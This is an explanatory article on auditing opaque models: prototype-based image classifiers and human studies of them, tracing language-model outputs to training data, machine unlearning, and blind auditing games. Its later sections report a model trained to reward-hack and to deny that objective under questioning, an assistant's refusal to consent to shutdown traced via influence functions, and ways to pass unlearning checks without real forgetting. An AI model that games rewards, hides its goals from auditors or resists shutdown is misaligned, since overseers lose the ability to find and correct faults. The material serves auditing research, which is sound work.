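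Retraining without the suspect records is the most thorough test, and it is practical for small classifiers. Su and colleagues fine-tuned their three mid-sized networks within a week of computing time on one machine with three graphics processors. For a model the size of Llama 3, an auditor could repeat the fine-tuning but not the original training, which gave the model most of its ability to recognize similar texts.

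## Image classifiers that show similar examples, and whether people can use them

An auditor with enough access can test an opaque embedding by experiment, but someone judging a single decision usually sees only the new case and a few stored examples. These help only if they let the person tell whether the decision was sound. Image classifiers are well suited to testing this because anyone can compare two pictures, and researchers have run experiments in which people do so.

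### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known classifier of this kind. Cynthia Rudin, who argued for models that need no separate explanation, is a co-author. ProtoPNet compares parts of a new photograph with prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs. For a collection covering 200 bird species it has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. It classifies a bird in four steps:

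1. A neural network divides the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells and computes an embedding for each cell.
2. For each prototype, the system measures the distance *d* between the prototype's embedding and that of each of the 49 cells.
3. It converts every distance into a similarity score, log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)], where ε is a tiny constant, and keeps the highest of the 49.
4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

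With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 for one of its wing. If both prototypes have a weight of 1, they add 10.9 points to the species' total. The user sees the matching region of the new photograph, the prototype and the score.

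A prototype starts training as a list of numbers that need not correspond to any picture. ProtoPNet later replaces it with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. The prototypes on the screen are therefore pieces of real training images, and their scores count toward the total. ProtoPNet compares a new image with only those 2,000 patches, but as with the wrapper boxes, the rest of the training data still affects the decision through the network's weights.

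ProtoPNet lost little accuracy compared with other classifiers of its time. Chen and colleagues built it on six common networks, and its accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%, compared with 74.6% to 82.3% for the same networks without prototypes. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points. Adding together the totals from three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but users then had thirty prototypes per species to look at.

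### When the network and the viewer disagree about similarity

"This looks like that" is a useful explanation only if the two image patches look alike to a person for the same reason that they have similar embeddings. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that this condition can fail, using two experiments in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*

In one experiment, researchers took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise, too faint for people to notice, chosen to make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird. In one case, a prototype of a head matched the bird's head before the change and its stomach afterward, with a higher score. The species prediction stayed correct throughout, so an auditor who checked only the predictions would have missed the mismatch.

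In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which left slight traces in the images. They then gave the trained network the same test photograph in compressed and original form. The two versions look nearly identical to a person, but the similarity scores were much lower for the original. The network had partly learned to recognise the compression, and the matched patches did not show this. A similar problem could arise if a hospital collected scans of sick patients from one machine and scans of healthy patients from another. Training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

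Even when every match looks right, the matches on the screen may not be enough to justify the decision. If the woodpecker's best prototypes add up to 20 points, that justifies the prediction only if no other species can reach 20, which the woodpecker's own prototypes can't show. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) describes a way to compute a set of similarity scores that guarantees the prediction whatever the remaining scores are, much like the sufficient reasons for a refused loan. On every dataset tested except handwritten digits, such a set contained more than ten scores on average. The paper concludes that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations were "misleading, or optimistic". *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to other prototype networks. The guarantee is useful to an auditor, but a person then has to look at a dozen or more pairs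 of patches to check one bird.

### Attempts at repair

Several newer systems try to make prototypes correspond to things that people can name. *ProtoMask* (2025) cuts the image into segments, such as a bird's head, so that each prototype covers a definite part. This makes it clearer which region a prototype refers to, but some segments cover most of the object, and many prototypes are duplicates. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flag a prototype whose matching patches seem to mix two ideas, sort the patches into two groups, and then judge whether the two resulting prototypes are more consistent than the original.

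Other researchers add prototypes to a large network that someone else has already trained. *OPAL* (2026) points out that if the large network stays fixed, the prototypes can be no better than the features it has already learned. If it has learned to recognise JPEG compression, tidier prototypes will not remove that feature.

*DisParQ* (2026) is one of the few repairs that developers have tested on people. Participants saw a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and had to pick the region that the model had matched to the prototype. Their odds of answering correctly were 1.5 times as high with DisParQ as with PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network. If PIP-Net users were right 50% of the time, DisParQ users would be right 60% of the time. People could better predict where the model would find a match, but the test did not measure whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

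Tests of any kind are rare in medicine, where bad explanations could do harm. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Of the 26 whose models explain predictions by image parts or past cases, only four tested whether the explanations were faithful. It proposes checking faithfulness first, then whether the explanation makes clinical sense, and finally whether it helps clinicians. For models that combine prototypes with other information, an even earlier check is to switch the prototypes off, because if the prediction stays the same, they were not determining it.

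### Whether people notice wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, nearly all of them laypeople. In one task, participants saw a photo of a bird, ProtoPNet's prediction with the species' name hidden, and its explanation, then judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones.

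Reviewers who performed like Kim and colleagues' participants would be poor auditors. If a model made 1,000 decisions and 100 were wrong, they would reject about 46 of the wrong decisions and 241 of the correct ones. Only 16% of the rejected decisions would be errors, compared with 10% in a random sample, and the reviewers would accept more than half of the errors.

In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same bird, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would give 25%. When the model's own prediction was correct, participants were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, which marks the regions that most affected a prediction on a heat map. This gap may overstate how well heat maps help people judge correctness, because participants could also tell from them which answer the model favoured about 69% of the time,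 and here that answer was always correct. When the model was wrong, their success with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues did not test ProtoPNet on such cases.

They also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. The ratings had no statistically significant relation to ProtoPNet's scores, so the mismatch between human and model judgments of similarity that Hoffmann and colleagues produced with noise and compression also seems to exist for ordinary photographs.

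A study that showed people whole images instead of patches had better results, at least for familiar objects. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 laypeople whether a network's label for an image was right. Everyone saw the network's confidence, a short definition of the label and three random training images with that label. Some people also saw a heat map. Others also saw the three training images with that label nearest to the new image in the network's embedding. The table gives the share of correct answers.

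| Extra help | ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest images helped people notice mistakes. For example, when a bee-eater was labelled as a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. With dogs, the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, and participants tended to accept the wrong label. Two thirds of the images in the pool had wrong labels, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group of participants scored on dogs.

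The pool was unusually difficult, partly because Nguyen and colleagues had altered a third of the images to fool the network. When they left those out and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur, participants who saw the nearest images judged 82.9% of the dog labels correctly. A rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.1%. So whether the nearest images help with dogs depends on how many images are hard or manipulated, and they are less likely to help an auditor who suspects manipulation.

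The neighbours in this study were not a full trace of the network's decision, because the network did not use them to decide and they all came from the predicted class. If the nearest image overall showed another breed, participants did not see it. A kNN wrapper would have listed that image among the five that voted, which might have warned them.

### Clinicians and other users

Laypeople are not trained auditors, and most cannot tell sparrow species apart. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bird experts might use the explanations differently. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images scored 76.7%, and the five who saw heat maps scored 68.0%. Laypeople who saw nearest images had done about as well as the researchers who saw them, so knowing how the method works may matter less than knowing the subject.

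Studies with medical staff are closer to professional use. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), Barnett, Guo and colleagues had eight medical professionals sort 100 recordings of brain activity into six categories. The participants' accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% when they saw the model's predictions together with a similar recording. But nobody saw the predictions alone, so the similar recording's contribution is unknown.

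Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured the effect of a model's estimates separately from the effect of its prototypes. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head, first alone, then with the estimate of an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally with the model's prototypes as well. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the prototypes added, but the last improvement was too small to rule out chance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

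Results varied widely between clinicians. With the prototypes, two clinicians reduced their error by 7.1 days, while another's grew by 4.6. Age and experience did not predict who would benefit. One clinician could not understand why some prototypes came from completely different stages of pregnancy. Confidence still rose slightly, so auditors can't assume that a reviewer who feels surer with examples is judging better. Nicolson and colleagues also checked how often the clinicians moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, and ignored it when it wasn't. This share rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, again a change that could be due to chance. The clinicians normally estimate gestational age by measuring the fetal head, so even they were not experts at this task.

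*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a study of a simulated racing car. One group of 25 people saw prototype images of the situations behind the car's decisions, and another 25 were told only that it had trained on millions of simulations. The first group was better at predicting the car's failures, including in unfamiliar situations, but was no more confident. Predicting failures is closer to an auditor's search for hidden behaviour than judging one label at a time. However, the second group saw no images, and ordinary pictures of the car driving might have helped too.

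### Examples and judgements of fairness

Bias is harder to see in examples than a wrong species. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 online workers predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend, which came from a simple statistical model trained on the data behind the COMPAS score. Each worker judged six cases with one of four kinds of explanation:

- Influence: how strongly each feature counts in the model.
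- Demographic: how many people in each category, such as an age group, reoffended.
- Sensitivity: which changes to the defendant's features would have reversed the prediction.
- Case-based: how many past defendants with identical features had the predicted outcome, or the nearest one if there were none.

In two of the six cases, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Workers generally rated these two cases as less fair than the others. The difference was larger with sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern the individual defendant, than with the two types of explanation that describe the model as a whole. The evidence was weaker for case-based explanations, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

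The two kinds of explanation probably worked in different ways. A sensitivity explanation states that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been white. A case-based explanation might report that 52% of identical defendants reoffended, from which the worker can see that the case was borderline but not that race changed the prediction. An auditor would still have to change the defendant's race and run the model again to find that out.

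The workers' ratings also depended on whether they thought using race was fair. About a third considered it fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than a version that Dodge and colleagues had corrected. Trained auditors should disagree less, because they apply a standard that specifies in advance whether using race is fair. But none of these experiments tested whether more trained auditors find a known defect in a model when they see stored examples than when they don't.

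### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, later raised four objections to explaining a model by similar cases and concluded that designers should not do it unless the model is kNN or something close to it. For other models, such an explanation is unfaithful because it implies that the model compared cases when it did not. The exception covers the models that Howso and others recommend for audits, but Dodge notes that the other objections may still apply to them.

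The paper begins by observing that people seem to dislike these explanations. Participants rated them as less fair than other kinds in an earlier study by Binns and colleagues, and again in Dodge's own. But the difference in Dodge's study was small, and half the workers were judging a model with a known racial bias, for which a low rating was reasonable. Even if people liked these explanations, that wouldn't make them good for auditing. A bigger worry is that examples can persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong, as they did in a study by van der Waa and colleagues that Dodge quotes. Similarly, HIVE's participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

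Dodge also objects that distance is a weak basis for an explanation. The same distance can be harmless in one place and reverse the decision in another, and relevant features may be missing. An insurer might compare drivers by age and mileage without knowing how much they drink. The evidence supports this objection, most clearly Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. With kNN, however, a poor distance function or a missing feature makes the decision itself worse. A faithful trace gives the auditor a chance to notice the problem, at least in a table with named columns.

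The third objection is that a few similar cases are weak evidence for a strong claim and sometimes contradict it. In 16% of the 2019 study's test cases, fewer than half of the defendants with identical features had the outcome that the model predicted. In kNN, the listed neighbours can't contradict a prediction made by simple majority vote between two options, because the prediction is their majority outcome. But a vote of three to two is still weak support. The objection applies to claims about the model as a whole, which need error rates, but not to finding mistakes in stored records.

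Finally, case-based explanation requires access to the training data and permission to show it. This is a serious restriction for the public, as the example of the bank's customers shows, but an auditor needs the data anyway to check where it came from. The size of the training data is a harder problem. Dodge gives the example of GPT-3, a language model trained on so much text that a designer cannot count on having easy access to the text, or any access at all.

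## Tracing an ordinary language model's output to its training data

Most language models have no datastore, and their developers rarely publish the training text. The case for stored records depends partly on the belief that nobody can trace such a model's output to its training data. Researchers have tried to do so by searching the training text for the words the model produced, or by estimating how the output would have changed if a training record had counted for slightly more or less. The estimates have become much more accurate since 2025, at least for small models. But an auditor who finds a bad record this way still has to remove its effect from the weights.

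### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data within seconds of an answer. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool highlighted the phrase and showed training documents that contain it word for word. For one OLMo model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

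Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training text, in alphabetical order of the words that follow. Suppose the whole training text is "the bank refused the loan". The index then has five entries:

1. bank refused the loan
2. loan
3. refused the loan
4. the bank refused the loan
5. the loan

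Suppose the model writes "the bank approved the loan". This sentence falls between entries 3 and 4 in alphabetical order. Entries that begin alike are next to each other, so the longest match must be with one of these two, and entry 4 shares the words "the bank". The tool repeats the lookup from each later word of the answer. It finds "bank", "the loan" and "loan", but no match starting at "approved". It then drops any match that lies inside a longer one, which leaves "the bank" and "the loan". Each starting word needs only one lookup, and doubling the training text adds about one step to each lookup.

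Most matches in a real answer are common phrases. The tool therefore multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds. It ran on one machine with no graphics processors but 40 terabytes of fast disk storage.

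The bank example also shows why matching text in a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the output. Both matching phrases come from a sentence that contradicts the answer. Liu and colleagues warn that the retrieved documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output. The tool doesn't use the model's weights, so it would have returned the same documents if another model had written the same sentence. When a phrase occurs in more than ten places, the tool shows ten of them at random.

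The model may also have learned a fact from documents that word it differently from the output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code whose identifiers, such as variable names, had been changed. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Every new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

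An auditor can still use the tool to establish data provenance. If a model reproduces a newspaper paragraph, a match proves that the paragraph was in the training data, though failing to find one proves little. To find out whether the paragraph affected the output, the auditor needs a method that accounts for the training process.

### How influence functions work

Influence functions come from statistics, where researchers used them in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can move an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. The influence of a training record on the model's result for a test case is

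influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(record).

The parts of the formula have the following meanings:

- *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
- ∇L(record) is the gradient of the loss on the training record. It lists, for each weight in the model, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
- ∇L(test) is the same list for the output under investigation. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up.
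- *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training records curves as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is small in directions where the other records strongly resist a change.

A negative influence means that giving the record more weight would lower the loss on the test case, so the record helped, while a positive influence means that the record did harm.

Take a model with a single weight θ, which predicts how many assignments a student will hand in by multiplying the student's weekly logins by θ. The loss is half the squared error, and training on 100 students gives θ = 3. One of them logged in twice a week and handed in 10 assignments, where the model predicts 6. The gradient is the number of logins times the error, or 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. A new student logs in once a week and hands in 4 assignments, where the model predicts 3, so the gradient for this test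 case is 1 × (3 − 4) = −1. In this model, *H* is the average of the squared logins. Suppose it is 4. Then

influence = −(−1) × ¼ × (−8) = −2.

The old student's record helped. Deleting it removes one hundredth of the total weight, so the formula predicts that the loss on the new student will rise by 2/100, or 0.02. Retraining without the record moves θ from 3 to about 2.98, and the loss actually rises by 0.0204. The formula would be less accurate with only ten students, predicting a rise of 0.20 when the true rise would be 0.25, because deleting one record in ten is not a small change.

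For a model with a billion weights, each gradient has a billion entries and *H* has a billion billion, which makes *H* too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided this by directly approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient. This product has to be computed once for each output and can then be combined with the gradient of every training record.

They also showed how influence differs from similarity. In a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, they found a training image of a seven that lowered the model's confidence that another image was a seven. The training image would have counted as support in a list of nearest neighbours with the same label.

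For a simple model that classifies handwritten digits, the predicted effects closely matched the results of removing images one at a time and retraining. The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is true of this model but usually not of neural networks. Koh and Liang also tested a small neural network, but they continued training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch. This is an easier test, since the weights are likely to stay close to their starting values.

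Grosse, Bae and colleagues extended the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They approximated *H* one layer at a time, left out part of the network and searched only a fraction of the training text. One output they traced was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the answer. One was from a political article stating that a government had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was from a science fiction story in which the computer Hal tells the crew that it enjoys working with them.

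The Hal passage is a plausible source, but the evidence is indirect. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions have matched retraining poorly in neural networks. They checked their estimates against a different quantity, roughly the effect of adjusting the finished network while keeping its weights and outputs close to what they were. It remains unknown whether the model would have consented to a shutdown if it had not been trained on text about Hal.

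### Scores against actual retraining

The usual way to check such estimates is the linear datamodelling score. The tester removes a random 1% of the training records, retrains the model and measures the loss on the test case, then repeats this with many other random selections. For each selection, the attribution method predicts the change in loss by adding up its estimates for the removed records. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the method ranks all the selections correctly and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

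*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to a perfect score. Its method works backward through the training run, from the last update to the first, to calculate how a slightly different weight on each record would have changed the final loss, rather than approximating *H* from the finished model's weights. It scored 0.96 on an image classifier, where the best earlier method scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97 for the records used in fine-tuning, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

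This success comes partly from asking a narrower question. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights and the order of the records, so the two training runs differ only in their data. This removes the chance variation that made Yadav and Chaudhuri's deletions hard to interpret. It also suits an auditor, who wants to know how a record affected the model in service rather than how it affects models of that kind on average.

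The drawback is that each output requires its own pass back through training, which takes about three to five times as much computing as training the model. For the image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The earlier methods take longer for a single output, but the time they need hardly grows with the number of outputs.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share computation between outputs. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many outputs. Their method, SPELL, chooses the combinations and estimates the individual outputs from them. They tested it on 500 outputs each from an image classifier and a small language model with 92 million parameters, retraining 300 times for each rate of removal. The table gives the scores with 1% of the records removed.

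| Backward passes for 500 outputs | Image classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact method) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than the other low-compute methods in the comparison, but an auditor would not want to blame a supplier's data based on a correlation of 0.39. The exact method is better for a few disputed outputs.

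Even a high score leaves some doubt about the deletions that matter to an auditor. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the score assumes the effect of a group of records is the sum of their separate effects. This assumption can fail, as with the kNN loan that passed by 8 votes to 3, which only several deletions together could reverse. The score also uses random selections, in which helpful and harmful records largely cancel out, whereas an auditor would delete the top-ranked records, which all push the output the same way. The safest course is to use the estimate to choose the records, then retrain once without them to see whether the output changes.

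### Do the estimates fail on large models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not. In one experiment, they fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples so that the models would answer dangerous requests. They then checked whether the example rated most influential for a harmful answer was itself harmful. When half the examples were harmful, three influence methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama 2. With 20 harmful examples among 250, they were right at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for picking an example at random. Choosing the example with the most similar embedding was right 97.7% of the time.

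Li and colleagues give three reasons: errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and a definition of influence based on changes in the weights, which may not change the model's behaviour. The results for MAGIC suggest that the approximations are the main problem, because the exact calculation worked well on a fine-tuned language model. The test also favours similarity, because it counts a record as correct if it belongs to the same category as the output. Nobody retrained the model without the chosen records to check whether they affected the output. A harmless example that taught the model to answer in numbered steps might have contributed to a harmful answer in that format, but the test would count it as wrong.

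A later benchmark avoids some of this ambiguity by using facts that the model can have learned from only one place. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the constant value that a made-up function returns. They then measured what share of the documents stating a fact each method found. TRAK, a well-known method, found about 90% when there was one document per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced its score to nearly zero. Embedding similarity, which did best in Li and colleagues' tests, did badly throughout, while an ordinary keyword search did well.

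Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. In standard training, a token to which the model gives probability *p* contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, the token that states the fact gets a factor of 0.01, while a token with *p* = 0.5 gets a factor of 0.5. The source of a fact therefore stands out less as the model learns the fact better, and averaging over the whole document further weakens the signal from the few relevant tokens.

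Their remedy is to drop the factor of 1 − *p* and count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of source documents found, by 35 to 72 percentage points depending on the method. They also tested the rankings on a separate set of real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. Its accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's usual ranking and by 40% with the factor removed. For the best method, the fall increased from 30% to 46%. The corrected rankings are better at finding documents that affect the model's accuracy, though the retrained models still got many of the facts right.

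These experiments concern fine-tuning, but a language model learns most of what it can use during pre-training, the much longer first stage on general text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on pre-training in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They kept the questions that only the model trained on the full text got right, and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential.

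For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten sentences were of the removed kind. For facts, the share was at most 35%, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Most of the sentences rated influential for the Wikipedia facts mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Sindlinger and colleagues consider this partly reasonable, because a model can learn from such sentences which answers are generally likely. But these sentences don't show where the model learned that Paris is the capital of France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair payments to authors or blame for the wrong supplier.

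*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports their claim about whose data mattered. An audit standard would therefore need to name the method in advance, as it does with the fairness measure.

### Accountable instance attribution

Weber, Goel and colleagues (2021) had earlier argued in *Longitudinal Distance* that methods for interpreting or explaining a model are not enough for accountability, which also requires an audit that others can reproduce and a way to change the system if a decision was unwarranted. In their view, such a change is difficult when one knows only which features mattered, but seems plausible once one knows which training records were responsible. They proposed a method much simpler than influence functions. The developer saves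 the network after every epoch, or pass through the training data. The distance between a new case and a training record is the share of saved networks that label the two differently. If nine of ten saved networks give them the same label, the distance is 0.1.

Weber and colleagues tested the idea on artificial records generated by seven equations, where the network had to name the equation behind each record. For 978 of 1,000 new cases, most of the nearest training records came from the right equation, slightly better than the network itself, which was right 968 times. But many records tie for nearest, because each distance depends on only 15 saved networks. In the cases where both the network and the nearest records were wrong, an average of 23,239 records tied. Weber and colleagues did not delete any of the nearest records and retrain, so the test does not show that those records were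 responsible for the network's answers.

The requirement to save the network during training is the more lasting part of the proposal. MAGIC also needs these intermediate states, along with the order of the records. A developer who keeps only the final weights would have to repeat the training before anyone could trace a decision this way, and the repeat might produce a slightly different model. Before training starts, an auditor should therefore ask the developer to keep these files.

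### Removing a record's effect

Once an auditor has found the responsible records, correcting the model means removing its dependence on them. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes retraining without the records as the gold standard but says it is too expensive for modern language models. Developers therefore use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model's weights. One common method reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the unwanted records. Since this can damage everything else the model has learned, developers usually combine it with further training on records they want to keep.

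Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the removed records. A standard test, TOFU, fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about invented authors, makes it unlearn some of those authors, and compares it with a model that was never trained on them. Outside such experiments, this second model does not exist, so auditors usually question the model instead. Suppose a company says it has removed Mrs Okafor's address from its language model. The auditor asks for the address, and the model replies that it doesn't know. That reply doesn't show whether the company removed the address or only taught the model not to give it in answer to that question. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes a family of methods that leave the weights unchanged and suppress the information through instructions in the prompt.

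The difference matters because suppressed information can be recovered. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) reviews studies in which people recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by rephrasing the question or attacking the model, and concludes that fine-tuning may change how a model retrieves knowledge without eliminating it. A model that was made to forget the Harry Potter books still retained traces of them. An auditor should ask for Mrs Okafor's address in several ways, and also ask for the addresses of people who do not exist. If the model invents addresses for them and refuses only for her, it has evidently been trained to treat her differently.

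*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides methods of verifying unlearning into those that test the model's responses and those that examine its parameters. Tests of responses are easier to apply, but they assume that a model that answers as if it had forgotten has changed internally. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents two attacks designed to exploit that assumption, and concludes that no existing check is both accurate and broadly applicable. A company that wants to avoid the cost of unlearning could therefore pass a test of responses without unlearning the data.

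A deployed system can also keep the address outside the model's weights, in a search index, a memory of past conversations or the files of another agent. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds that testing the model alone is not enough to show that the information has been removed from such stores, or that it will not return after later updates.

All of these methods also need a list of what to forget, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that developers often disclose little or none of the pre-training text needed to compile one. Even with a good list, full retraining may not remove a fact. The Wikipedia model in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment got roughly 660 of the tested facts right. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, then trained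 a new model. It failed on 261 of these facts but still got about 400 right. Their filters may have missed some sentences, or the model may have guessed the answers from related facts. So deleting Mrs Okafor's records may satisfy her legal request and still leave a model that can guess where she lives.

### How far the gap has narrowed

An opaque model's output can now be traced to its training data. For records used in fine-tuning a small model, the exact method predicts the effect of deletions very accurately. In one respect, its trace is more complete than that of a kNN wrapper on a neural network, because it follows a record's effect through all the weights that fine-tuning changed. The wrapper's list of neighbours omits the training records' effect on the embedding.

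If pre-training a model took three months, tracing one of its outputs exactly to the pre-training data would take roughly nine to fifteen months on the same hardware. Methods that use less compute might work better on large models than on small ones, but checking this with the linear datamodelling score would require retraining a large model hundreds of times, so nobody is likely to do it soon. An outside auditor would also need the training data and the saved states of the training run, far more than the table and distance function needed to audit plain kNN.

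The gap is wider for correction. In plain kNN, deleting a row removes its vote exactly and at once, and the same is true of a text in a datastore if the network never trained on it. For a neural network, only retraining gives comparable assurance. A bank that fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 of its own loan files could do this by repeating the fine-tuning on the original model without the faulty files. It could not do the same for a prejudice learned in pre-training, so it would have to ask the model's developer, who would probably offer approximate unlearning and a test of responses as proof.

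## Blind audits of a language model with a hidden objective

A bank that accepts a test of a model's responses as proof that a fault is gone needs to know how much such tests miss. Ordinary audits don't show this, because when auditors find nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a language model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. These exercises, called auditing games, measure how well auditors can find faults in an opaque model without first making it transparent.

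### Four teams and one planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Late in training, developers often use a program to score a language model's answers, then adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model can end up producing whatever scores highly, even where users would not want it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Marks and colleagues made it their model's hidden objective. They trained the model on invented documents that described the behaviour, then trained it not to admit to the objective when asked.

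Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The fourth seems to have failed because it had less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast this team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, with a successful team that had the model's weights and training data.

Auditing the model through conversation alone would be difficult, because direct questions were useless against a model trained not to confess and the symptoms of reward hacking can look like harmless quirks. However, only one team had black-box access, so its failure could also reflect less skill or worse luck.

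### Replaying the game with AI agents

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that played the same game with a chat window, a search of the training data, and interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activations. It found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

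Winning depended mainly on the interpretability tools and the search of the training data. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. An auditor with only a chat window could have received the same reply, but would have had to ask about travel and then find the advice suspicious.

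Searching the training data also helps by suggesting what to test. It had an unusual advantage here because some documents described the behaviour the auditors were looking for. A developer's real training data would rarely describe the model's fault. An auditor would more often find material that might have caused a fault, and would still have to test whether it did.

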